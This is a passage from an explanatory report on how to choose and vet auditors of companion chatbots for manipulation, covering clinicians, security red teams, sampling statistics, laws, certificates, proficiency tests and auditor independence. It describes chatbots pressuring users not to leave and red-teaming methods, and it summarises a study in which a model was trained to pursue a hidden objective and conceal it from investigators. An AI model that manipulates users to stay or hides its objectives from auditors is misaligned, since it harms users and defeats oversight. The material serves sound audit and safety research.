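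Expert guidance seems to have made a large difference. In spotting bad sources, the software built with it agreed with the experts' verdicts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two AI coding agents that wrote their own rules. However, those agents saw no expert verdicts and could revise only once, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap came from the interviews and how much from having examples to learn from. In ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, even the software built with expert guidance had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts.

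All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, so they have an interest in the method's success. They concede that expert consensus isn't the same as truth, that another panel might set different standards, and that forcing each case into a single verdict hides real ambiguity. They also say that each new subject needs its own experts and standards, so a judge built for news may not be able to assess a companion app.

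Manipulation would be a harder subject than news. Anyone can look up whether a government controls a broadcaster, but no public record shows whether a chatbot's goodbye is manipulative. If every clinician on the panel overlooked a chatbot's hint, as the user was leaving, that it had one more thing to say, the software would overlook it too, in a million conversations, and its agreement with the experts would still look excellent.

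### Where clinical training runs out

Goldfarb and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that trustworthy expert intuition requires a field with real regularities and long practice with feedback. A psychiatrist who treats bipolar disorder has at least some of both, because patients come back and the psychiatrist learns which warning signs mattered. That experience is valuable when auditors have to judge severity.

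Clinicians get no feedback on whether a sales pitch or a political message changed someone's mind unfairly, and patients don't come back to the clinic because an app kept them chatting for an extra minute and a half. Clinicians may also overestimate an app's danger, because they see the people who became ill and seldom meet the healthy users who make up most of its audience.

SIM-VAIL shows the difference in focus. Its simulated users push for something unhealthy, and the chatbot fails by giving in. In the companion app, the user wants to go to bed and the character pushes them to stay. Chatbots scored significantly lower for concerning behaviour when SIM-VAIL simulated healthy users, but the farewells De Freitas and colleagues studied worked on ordinary adults.

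The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* reprints the doctors' instructions, which list nine kinds of concerning reply, such as romanticising symptoms or encouraging emotional dependence. None of the nine is about keeping someone in a conversation for the company's benefit, so a doctor who followed the instructions would probably have rated the hint that there was one more thing to say as safe. SIM-VAIL does have a scale for emotional manipulation, but it is one of the 26 scales that the team left out of its main results.

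For the companion app, a psychiatrist or clinical psychologist should lead in judging severity, with a specialist in adolescents if teenagers use the app. An ethics consultant could help with questions such as whether a user who chose a possessive character has agreed to its guilt trips. Neither has the training to estimate how often the app manipulates healthy users or how well the manipulation works on them. A clinician who applies to lead the whole audit should be able to name the colleague who will run the experiments.

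## Security red teams

Of the four professions, only security testers are paid to make systems misbehave. If asked to examine the companion app, they would open an account that evening and start saying goodnight to see how it responds. Their work makes them good at finding manipulative replies, but they have little practice estimating how often ordinary users receive them.

### How a commissioned test runs

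If the company behind the app wants to know whether an outsider could read its users' chats, it can hire a firm to run a penetration test, in which testers attack a system as a real intruder would. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls for managers to approve the test in writing before it begins. Attacking the system without that permission could be a crime.

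The red team and its client then agree on the scope. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre approves testing companies, and its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires them to identify the system, the threats and the types of test. If a client asks for a test that won't show how vulnerable the system is, the company must say so. If the client insists, the company must record both its advice and the client's decision in the report.

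The testers next look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Their aim, in NIST's words, is "to prove that a vulnerability exists". Automated scanners raise many false alarms, so a tester confirms a suspected flaw by exploiting it, for example by opening one test user's chats from another's account. The testers rate each flaw high, medium, low or informational, and send the client a private report with a remedy for each one. After the client makes the repairs, the testers can attack again to see whether the repairs work. NCSC doesn't require this retest, but firms sell it, and Pen Test Partners' *CHECK penetration testing* lists it as a service.

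Large financial firms in the EU face stricter red-team tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires a public authority to approve the scope and plan, and the attack on live systems to last at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the attack, because staff who expected it would be more alert than usual. The testers report within four weeks and later replay the attack with the staff who defended against it. The firm must also submit a repair plan that gives the root cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

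### How testers qualify

OffSec, a security training company, runs a practical exam called OSCP+. Candidates get 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a practice network, under supervision and without AI chatbots. They then have 24 hours to write a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack step by step. The pass mark is 70 out of 100, and a candidate who breaks into a machine but documents it badly can score nothing for it.

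Companies can also get accreditation from CREST, which has more than 500 member companies, according to its *Our Mission*. CREST assesses a company's written policies, processes and procedures before admitting it, and does a lighter check every year. Individual testers sit separate exams, so a client should ask which certificates its own testers hold. The EU's rules for financial firms also require the lead tester to have five years of experience and at least two colleagues to have two years each. The testers must provide five references and carry professional indemnity insurance.

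These qualifications show that someone can break into computers, and there is now one for attacking AI as well. OffSec's *AI-300* course leads to a 24-hour practical exam, with the first dates available from July 2026. The syllabus covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in AI applications, agents and the infrastructure behind them (OffSec, 2026). An AI character that pleads with a user to stay isn't a vulnerability in that sense, because nobody has broken in and the app is working as built.

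### What carries over to manipulation

The most useful thing security red teamers bring to a manipulation audit is their suspicion of safeguards. When they hear that an app has a policy against pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, they will assume that the policy fails somewhere and look for the place. Their practice of testing in secret is also useful. If the company's engineers know which accounts belong to the auditor, they could make the app behave better on those accounts, so the auditor should open some that the company can't identify.

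Many security testers also have experience manipulating people. They practise social engineering, such as phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who has forgotten a password. NIST lists the skills required as the ability "to influence and persuade people" and to stay composed under pressure. A tester with this experience would probably recognise false urgency in a chatbot's reply, but might not be able to tell whether it worked. In social engineering, the tester knows the trick worked because the target gives up the password. If a chatbot pleads with a user not to go to bed and she chats for another ten minutes, nobody can tell from the transcript whether the plea kept her there or she had changed her mind for another reason.

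A manipulation auditor should document findings as thoroughly as a candidate for OSCP+, a penetration-testing certification. Because a chatbot's replies vary, the auditor also has to record the app's version, the whole conversation and how many of the repeated attempts produced the reply. A second team can then check a finding such as "the chatbot begged in 7 of 20 attempts".

Responsible disclosure needs more adjustment. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the company privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish, because criminals could use the details. Criminals have no use for the fact that a character begs users to stay, and users are already being exposed to the begging, so a long silence would mainly protect the company. A few weeks should be enough for it to correct factual errors and fix anything dangerous. The retest should use new goodbyes, in case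 the engineers have fixed only the character's responses to the ones in the report.

Severity ratings from security testing transfer badly to audits for manipulation. NCSC has testers consider the impact on the customer, meaning the organisation that ordered the test. This works in security because a company and its users both want intruders kept out. But the company behind the companion app earns more when users stay up late, so a flaw that keeps them awake could be rated "low" for its impact on the customer.

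The practical exam is worth copying. A regulator could give each candidate a day with a chatbot, perhaps after planting faults in it, and ask for a report with findings that another team can reproduce. That would reveal more about a candidate's skill than an interview about past projects.

### Red teams that look for manipulation

AI companies have widened red teaming well beyond security, and some of the people who do it have no background in hacking. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine manual exercises that used experts in the subject being tested and four that used expert red-teamers. To test for manipulation, red-teamers typically play a lonely, distressed or deluded user over a long conversation and see whether the chatbot flatters them, encourages the delusion or makes them dependent on it.

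Software can generate the test messages and score the replies, but Microsoft's red team thinks people must stay involved, partly because some judgements take emotional intelligence (*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). The team suggests asking, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" That question should catch a guilt trip, but it would be much worse at catching sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly.

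SIM-VAIL, the psychiatrists' audit of nine chatbots, used automated red teaming of this kind, with 90 conversations for each chatbot. A buyer can use its scores to compare how chatbots respond to the same pressure, but not to estimate how many real users get a concerning reply.

Test conditions can greatly change how often a model manipulates. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate as when given only a goal.

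### Existence and frequency

A single reply is enough to prove that the character can beg a user to stay. A manipulation audit must also establish how often this happens to ordinary users who are not trying to break the system and just want to end the chat and go to bed.

If the auditor draws 300 of the app's conversations at random and finds no manipulative replies, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all conversations contain one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), by the same arithmetic as for Flourish's 200 clean goodbyes. In a service with a million conversations a day, about 10,000 a day could still contain a manipulative reply.

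Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three, by which the upper limit after n clean conversations is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Random conversations, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Manipulative conversations a day, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Security testers may be used to setting sample sizes as a percentage of the total. The UK government's *IT Health Check (ITHC) supporting guidance* lets organisations with many devices test a sample, as long as it includes at least 10% of them. For conversations, the size of the sample matters far more than its share of the total. An auditor learns about as much from a random sample of 300 conversations whether it is drawn from ten thousand or a million.

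The limits in the table assume that the conversations are independent and that the auditor recognises every manipulative reply. If the 300 conversations come from 30 users with ten each, and one user's conversations are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), they are worth only about 158 independent ones:

300 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 158

The upper limit then rises to about 1.9%. If the auditor's software also misses half of the manipulative replies, the limit doubles again, to nearly 4%.

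A hand-picked set of attacks, however large, can't show how often a system manipulates people in ordinary use. If 60 of 300 hostile messages make a companion app's character beg, the 20% rate applies only to the messages the team chose, and a more skilful team might have reached 60%. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a system could also pass every test in an attack set and still fail with nearly all its real users, if they write things the set doesn't contain. For example, the app might stay polite through 300 provocations but pressure every user who types "night x" to stay. Kaur compared two widely used attack sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the attacks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages.

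Trials are also harder to count when testers adapt. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, the messages aren't independent, so together they count as one trial. To run a second, someone has to start over.

A failed attack is not always strong evidence in the app's favour either. Suppose a team can make the character beg in 90% of attempts on apps known to be clingy and 10% of attempts on apps known to be harmless. If it then fails with the companion app, the odds that the app is clingy fall by a factor of nine. But if the team also succeeds in 85% of attempts on harmless apps, the same failure lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur notes that AI companies almost never publish the figures needed for this calculation.

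The choice of judge also matters. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many had taken their definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge without stating it. The researchers then had eight automated judges score identical replies. The success rate varied by judge, and in one comparison the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. They tested only two models, with English prompts from one dataset, so other tests might show a smaller effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly argues from measurement theory that two success rates are comparable if they rest on the same idea of success and each measures it properly.

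Red teams are better than random sampling at finding rare but severe failures. Suppose that in one conversation in 100,000, an AI character urges a suicidal user to stay and talk instead of calling for help. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would happen ten times a day, but a random sample of 300 conversations would have only about a 0.3% chance of including a case. A red team that plays suicidal users might find one in an afternoon. An auditor should use both methods and report the results separately.

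### Legal protection for outside testers

Unlike a commissioned auditor, a university team that opens fifty accounts to test how the companion app handles goodbyes has no contract with the company, and it may be breaking the app's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes how some companies had used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data on their systems. A company can also close the team's accounts.

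Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would agree not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for this research (a technical safe harbour). Longpre and colleagues also wanted someone other than the company to decide what counts as good faith. None of the seven developers they assessed offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

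Progress since then has been partial. The US Department of Justice had already announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, saying this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also binds only prosecutors, so companies can still sue researchers.

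In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform that pays outsiders to find security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action against researchers, and support them if a third party makes a claim against them. The last promise would matter for the companion app, because the larger developer that supplies its model might object to the tests even if the app's own company didn't. But adoption is voluntary, and in early 2026 testers in the United States still depended largely on promises from prosecutors and companies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a federal safe harbour.

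The largest AI companies have kept more control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network and commissions their work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic protects researchers who look for vulnerabilities but expects them to do only what is "minimally required" to show that one exists. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, describes bounties at both companies that focus on biological risks and require an application and a non-disclosure agreement.

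It makes sense for security testers to stop once they have proved a flaw exists, because a tester who has opened one stranger's chat has no good reason to open another. An auditor who followed the same rule for manipulation would stop the first time the app responded to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay, long before collecting enough evidence to estimate how often this happens. The written authorisation for an audit of the companion app should therefore permit thousands of repeated conversations, and both the app's company and the model's developer should sign it.

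## How to check that an auditor is competent

None of the four professions covers the whole job, so you can't tell from a job title whether someone can audit the companion app. Several recent laws and codes address who may audit AI systems, but most concern other dangers, and the one that clearly covers manipulation lets AI developers decide which evaluators are good enough.

### The EU's Code of Practice

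Appendix 3.5 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits the developers of the most powerful models to using independent external evaluators as well as their own testers. The evaluators need "significant domain expertise" in the risk they assess, experience in testing models and sound information security. The risks include large-scale harmful manipulation, but the Code doesn't bind the company behind the companion app, which only rents its model from a developer.

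The Code also suggests qualifications for evaluation teams. Any of these will do:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience in a neighbouring one.

The last option is lenient because testing for manipulation is a new field. For example, someone who has spent three years writing notifications that bring users back to an app may have directly relevant knowledge. The team as a whole must still combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk.

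Appendix 3.5 of the Code lets a developer skip the external evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But the developer also judges the applicants, so it could set its requirements too high and truthfully report that nobody met them. Before the Code was final, the think tank interface had proposed a similar exemption after a four-week search, together with an accreditation scheme for assessors, which the appendix doesn't include.

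The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the European Commission, is also buying its own expertise. The fourth of the six lots in its tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers harmful manipulation. Contractors will model how harm could occur, build tests that stay private to the Commission, and run red-team exercises and experiments on request. The six lots are worth €9,080,000 in total, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*, or about €1.5 million each on average. The AI safety non-profit FAR.AI will do the red teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), doesn't name the lead contractor.

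### American laws and promises

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares eight US laws and bills on AI auditors. Many of these rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a public authority approves to assess AI systems. The table compares four of the enacted laws with the EU's Code.

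| Rule | Who must have an audit | What it asks of auditors | Does it cover manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories with the most powerful models, with exemptions | Expertise in the risk and experience in testing models | Yes, on a large scale |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | "Sufficient technical expertise", with detailed criteria due by 2028 | Not by name |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Entry in a state registry, due by 2029 | No particular risk specified |
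| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | State approval, for up to five bodies | Depends on the state's risk standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Competence and financial independence | Only as part of catastrophic risk |

An early version of California's SB 813 would have required applicants to explain how they would reduce several risks, including "malign persuasion", according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, mentions neither persuasion nor psychology. The state agency that writes the criteria must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it doesn't have to include anyone who studies people. The agency could still require behavioural expertise, since the law lists only the minimum it must consider.

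Registration under AB 1405 will also be weak evidence of competence. CalMatters quotes the bill's official summary as "allowing" auditors to register, while Kalkar and colleagues read the bill as requiring them to. CIO Dive describes standards of independence, transparency and integrity for registered auditors, but an auditor could meet all three without knowing how to test whether a chatbot manipulates users who say goodbye.

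Under Connecticut's pilot, which is part of a broader bill (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five entities to assess companies. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. If the state's standards covered emotional dependence, the companion app's company might want such an assessment, and the state would then have to decide who was fit to carry it out.

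Illinois has the only enacted audit requirement of the four, with detailed rules on auditor competence, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risk. An AI character that keeps a million people up late is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk.

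An Ohio bill might suit a manipulation auditor better. It would license independent verification organisations for whatever risks they choose to assess, provided their methods are rigorous enough, and the state could withdraw a licence if the methods became obsolete. None of the eight measures specifically concerns companion apps or children's chatbots. However, Kalkar and colleagues were looking for laws about auditors and verification bodies, so their list could miss an audit duty in a child-safety law.

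Six AI companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before those standards exist. An audit of internal controls might not cover manipulation at all.

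### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires audits of some hiring software but doesn't set a test of competence for the auditors. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers can't use certain software to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules bar auditors who helped to build, sell or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but they don't require auditors to have any training or experience or to pass an exam.

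The rules specify the calculation. If the software selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the auditor divides 30 by 40 and reports an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the software picks people who can do the job.

*Auditing Work* (Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. It concludes that the law had not created an effective audit regime, partly because the law didn't clearly define which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers had to work that out among themselves. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), students searched for the published audits of 391 employers and found 18. Some of the other employers may have had nothing to publish,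 but outsiders couldn't tell, because each employer decides whether the law applies to its software.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. The city's agency had looked at the same companies and found one case.

An exam for auditors wouldn't have fixed most of this, since the main failures were in the law's coverage and enforcement. But New York did tell auditors how to calculate the ratio, so two auditors with the same hiring data should get the same result. A law that simply ordered an independent manipulation audit would leave each auditor to choose the test conversations, the codebook and the judge. The companion app's company could then choose the auditor whose methods suited it best, without anyone breaking a rule.

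### What the certificates examine

Candidates may offer certificates as proof of competence. ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. A certifier that meets the standard should be able to tell whether the companion app's company has a working process for assessing harm to users. This assurance is useful, but it is much the same kind that PwC gave about Facebook's privacy programme.

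ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification. They answer 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Someone who passes should know how to check whether a company monitors its models, but none of the three subjects is about how a system influences its users' decisions.

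ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria for particular laws, including the EU AI Act, and certifies people who take its courses and pass its exams. Its auditors may therefore at least have encountered the ban on manipulative systems in Article 5 of the Act. They would be useful when the team turns that article into a codebook, but the certificate doesn't show that they can run the experiment that follows.

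None of these schemes requires anyone to find manipulation in a working chatbot. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet. They propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, with regular renewal and specialisms by sector or region, modelled on an AI governance certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. That certificate is also based on a multiple-choice exam, so a close copy wouldn't test whether someone can find manipulation either. They also propose proficiency tests, which are more promising.

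### Proficiency tests

A proficiency test tests examiners on cases whose answers the tester already knows. For example, a test provider might send a forensic laboratory pairs of fingerprints, some from the same finger and some not. The examiners report which pairs match, and the provider marks their answers. In a blind test, the pairs arrive disguised as an ordinary case, so the examiners don't know to take special care. The Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed such cases into its routine work for years.

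Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take similar tests, blind where feasible. Accredited bodies would run them under ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency testing. Evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply the method, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

A regulator would find it hard to pass off a whole test audit as a real one, because an auditor might do only three or four a year and would probably notice that the client had no users. Testing parts of the work is easier. The regulator could slip 50 conversations with known answers into the thousands that the auditor's readers are already judging, and see how many of the 50 they get right.

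A badly run testing scheme can become too easy. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's scientific advisers, says that the head of a leading test provider told them the forensic community prefers easy tests. The laboratories are the provider's customers, so it has little reason to set hard tests. Whoever sets the tests for manipulation auditors should not depend on fees from the candidates.

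### The auditing game

AI researchers have tried something close to a proficiency test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue an objective without disclosing it. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

The objective was to please reward models, which are programs that score a language model's replies during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It began to exploit others too, which suggested that it had learned the general objective rather than a list of tricks. Finally, they trained it to conceal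 the objective when people asked about it.

The teams had up to three days. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the data for suspicious documents, prompted the model in ways that exposed the objective, and used tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not identify the objective.

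This closely resembles the companion app's problem. The app's character may have learned a general habit of prolonging conversations, and the clinging goodbye is only one example. An auditor who stops after finding the goodbye could miss the general habit.

However, the game was an imperfect test of auditors. The teams differed in access as well as skill, so the fourth team's failure isn't evidence that its members were less competent. Every team also examined the same model, which did have a planted quirk, so a team that suspected every model would have done well. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes more models with planted quirks, which Anthropic's researchers later built to test automated auditors. The quirks include flattery and a habit of forming emotional bonds with users, so a test for manipulation could build on these models.

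### Twenty chatbots

A regulator could test an auditor with 20 versions of a companion chatbot, ten of them secretly altered to manipulate users. One altered version might hint that it has news whenever a user says goodnight, and another might praise users who complain about their friends. A third might behave well in English but pressure users to stay when they chat in Portuguese. A fourth might beg users not to leave, but only those who have mentioned a death. The unaltered versions should include some very affectionate characters, to catch auditors who treat all warmth as manipulation. The auditor should have the same access as in a real audit and shouldn't know how many versions the regulator altered.

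If the candidate finds eight of the ten, their estimated detection rate is 80%, but with only ten chatbots the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%. At the low end, the candidate would miss more than half of manipulative chatbots. If the regulator altered 100 versions and the candidate found 80, the interval would shrink to about 71% to 87%, though few candidates would have time for a test that long.

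The regulator must count false alarms too, because a candidate who flags all 20 versions will find all ten altered ones. Suppose an auditor flags 80% of manipulative apps and 20% of harmless ones, and one app in ten on the market is manipulative. Among 100 apps, the auditor would correctly flag eight and wrongly flag 18, so more than two thirds of the accusations would be false.

A sensible pass mark might be finding at least eight altered versions with no more than two false alarms. The table shows how often candidates of different ability would pass, assuming each verdict is independent.

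| Altered versions the candidate finds in the long run | Unaltered versions the candidate wrongly flags | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 20% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 86% |

The test is very good at stopping people who guess, but poor at telling mediocre candidates from good ones. About one in seven mediocre candidates (second row) would pass, and about one in seven good ones (last row) would fail. Letting candidates retake the test would help the good ones, but would also raise the pass rate for mediocre ones to 27%. A regulator could use the test to exclude the weakest candidates and judge the rest on their written reports.

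The test also covers only part of the audit. The regulator knows which versions it altered, but not whether the alterations change what users do, so finding the clinging chatbots shows skill in measuring propensity, not efficacy. To test skill in measuring efficacy, the regulator could give candidates data from invented experiments with known effects. In one data set, the users who slept worst would have dropped out, making a harmful chatbot look safe. In another, repeated goodbyes from a few people would make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. A good candidate should spot both problems.

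There is no answer key for how severe a case is. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study agreed with each other too little for their judgements to serve as one. A regulator could at least give the candidate the same case twice, a week apart, and check whether they rate its severity the same way.

Kalkar and colleagues add that applying a method well doesn't make it valid. A candidate might score 20 out of 20 using a codebook that leaves out the tactic that works best on real users. They want separate research bodies to validate the methods and auditors to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. An auditor of the companion app would have to make that disclosure about long-term dependence.

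A company or regulator that needs an auditor this year can't wait for any of this. It could pay an outside engineer to prepare five versions of a chatbot, then give each shortlisted candidate two days to test them. Five versions are far too few to rank the candidates by score, but the candidates' reports would still show who repeated their tests, who looked for manipulation beyond the goodbyes, and who was willing to admit that they could have missed something when they found nothing.

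### Approval by category

Passing a test on companion chatbots shouldn't qualify an auditor to assess every other kind of system. Kalkar and colleagues recommend approving organisations for defined categories of work. In their example, an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be able to assess a system's cybersecurity abilities. The same reasoning applies within manipulation, because a team that measures how chatbots change adults' views on public policy may know little about a fourteen-year-old's attachment to a chatbot playing the role of a boyfriend.

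The categories can also be too narrow. If a regulator created separate categories for bereaved users, teenagers and each language, some would have no approved auditor for years. Under a rule like the EU's, companies could then report that they had searched and found nobody. A regulator might do better to start with a single category for companion chatbots and require extra expertise when an audit covers children or people with a mental illness.

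If no single organisation has all the skills, Kalkar and colleagues would let several form a consortium or hire specialist subcontractors, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable. The AI Office already buys expertise this way. FAR.AI leads the consortium for its contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with two partners and three subcontractors that together cover biology, threat modelling and building tests.

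If one organisation leads the consortium, members can't blame one another when the audit goes wrong. But the lead organisation may not understand the work it answers for, as can happen when an accounting firm hires a psychologist. The consortium should therefore take the proficiency test together, as the teams in the auditing game did. Testing each member alone would miss mistakes that arise when one member uses another's work, such as when the engineers' software incorrectly applies a codebook written by the clinicians.

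The people who take the test should also do the audit. Otherwise, a firm could win approval with a distinguished experimental psychologist and then send two recent graduates. Kalkar and colleagues propose making an organisation's approval depend on its staff holding current certificates. Until these certificates exist, the contract for the companion app's audit can name the people responsible for each step and require the client's consent before the firm replaces any of them.

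Kalkar and colleagues want the approving body to keep checking auditors after it approves them, by inspecting some audits chosen at random, some with especially high stakes, and some that drew credible complaints. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and an auditor could lose its approval for serious or repeated failures.

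All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and to Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, which work on AI evaluation, so they could gain from a larger market for it. But their scheme would be demanding for evaluators, including their own organisations. It would also be expensive to run for a field with so few practitioners, and they accept that regulators would have to phase it in. For now, they suggest checking technical expertise, subject knowledge and documented quality control, all of which can already be checked. For the companion app, subject knowledge should mean experience with people who use such apps, as well as with the models behind them.

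## Independence: who selects and pays the auditor and controls publication

A team that passes every proficiency test can still write a lenient report if the company behind the companion app chose the team and might hire it again. Almost every auditor claims to be independent, but such a general claim is hard to check. Six facts are easier to check because contracts, invoices and emails record them: who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who approves the auditor's staff, who can edit or delay the report, and what else the auditor sells to the company.

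If the company makes all six decisions, the audit could find no problems without anyone lying. The company could pick a firm that already advises it on keeping subscribers, limit the audit to goodbyes in English, turn down the one psychologist who has criticised companion apps in print, and take four months to comment on the draft.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But the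 plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

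1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. They sent engineering college staff, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks (a back-check).
4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

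The researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system. In 29% of these cases, the auditor had reported pollution within the legal limit when it was above it. The new arrangement cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement, and a competence test wouldn't have produced it.

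Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Nobody has yet enforced the EU's ban on manipulative AI, so the companion app's company may have less to fear from an honest audit.

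### How far the result carries over

Because Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, their experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would do little if plants could still pick auditors known to be lenient, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system. These are clues to the changes' separate effects, but neither comes from a randomised comparison.

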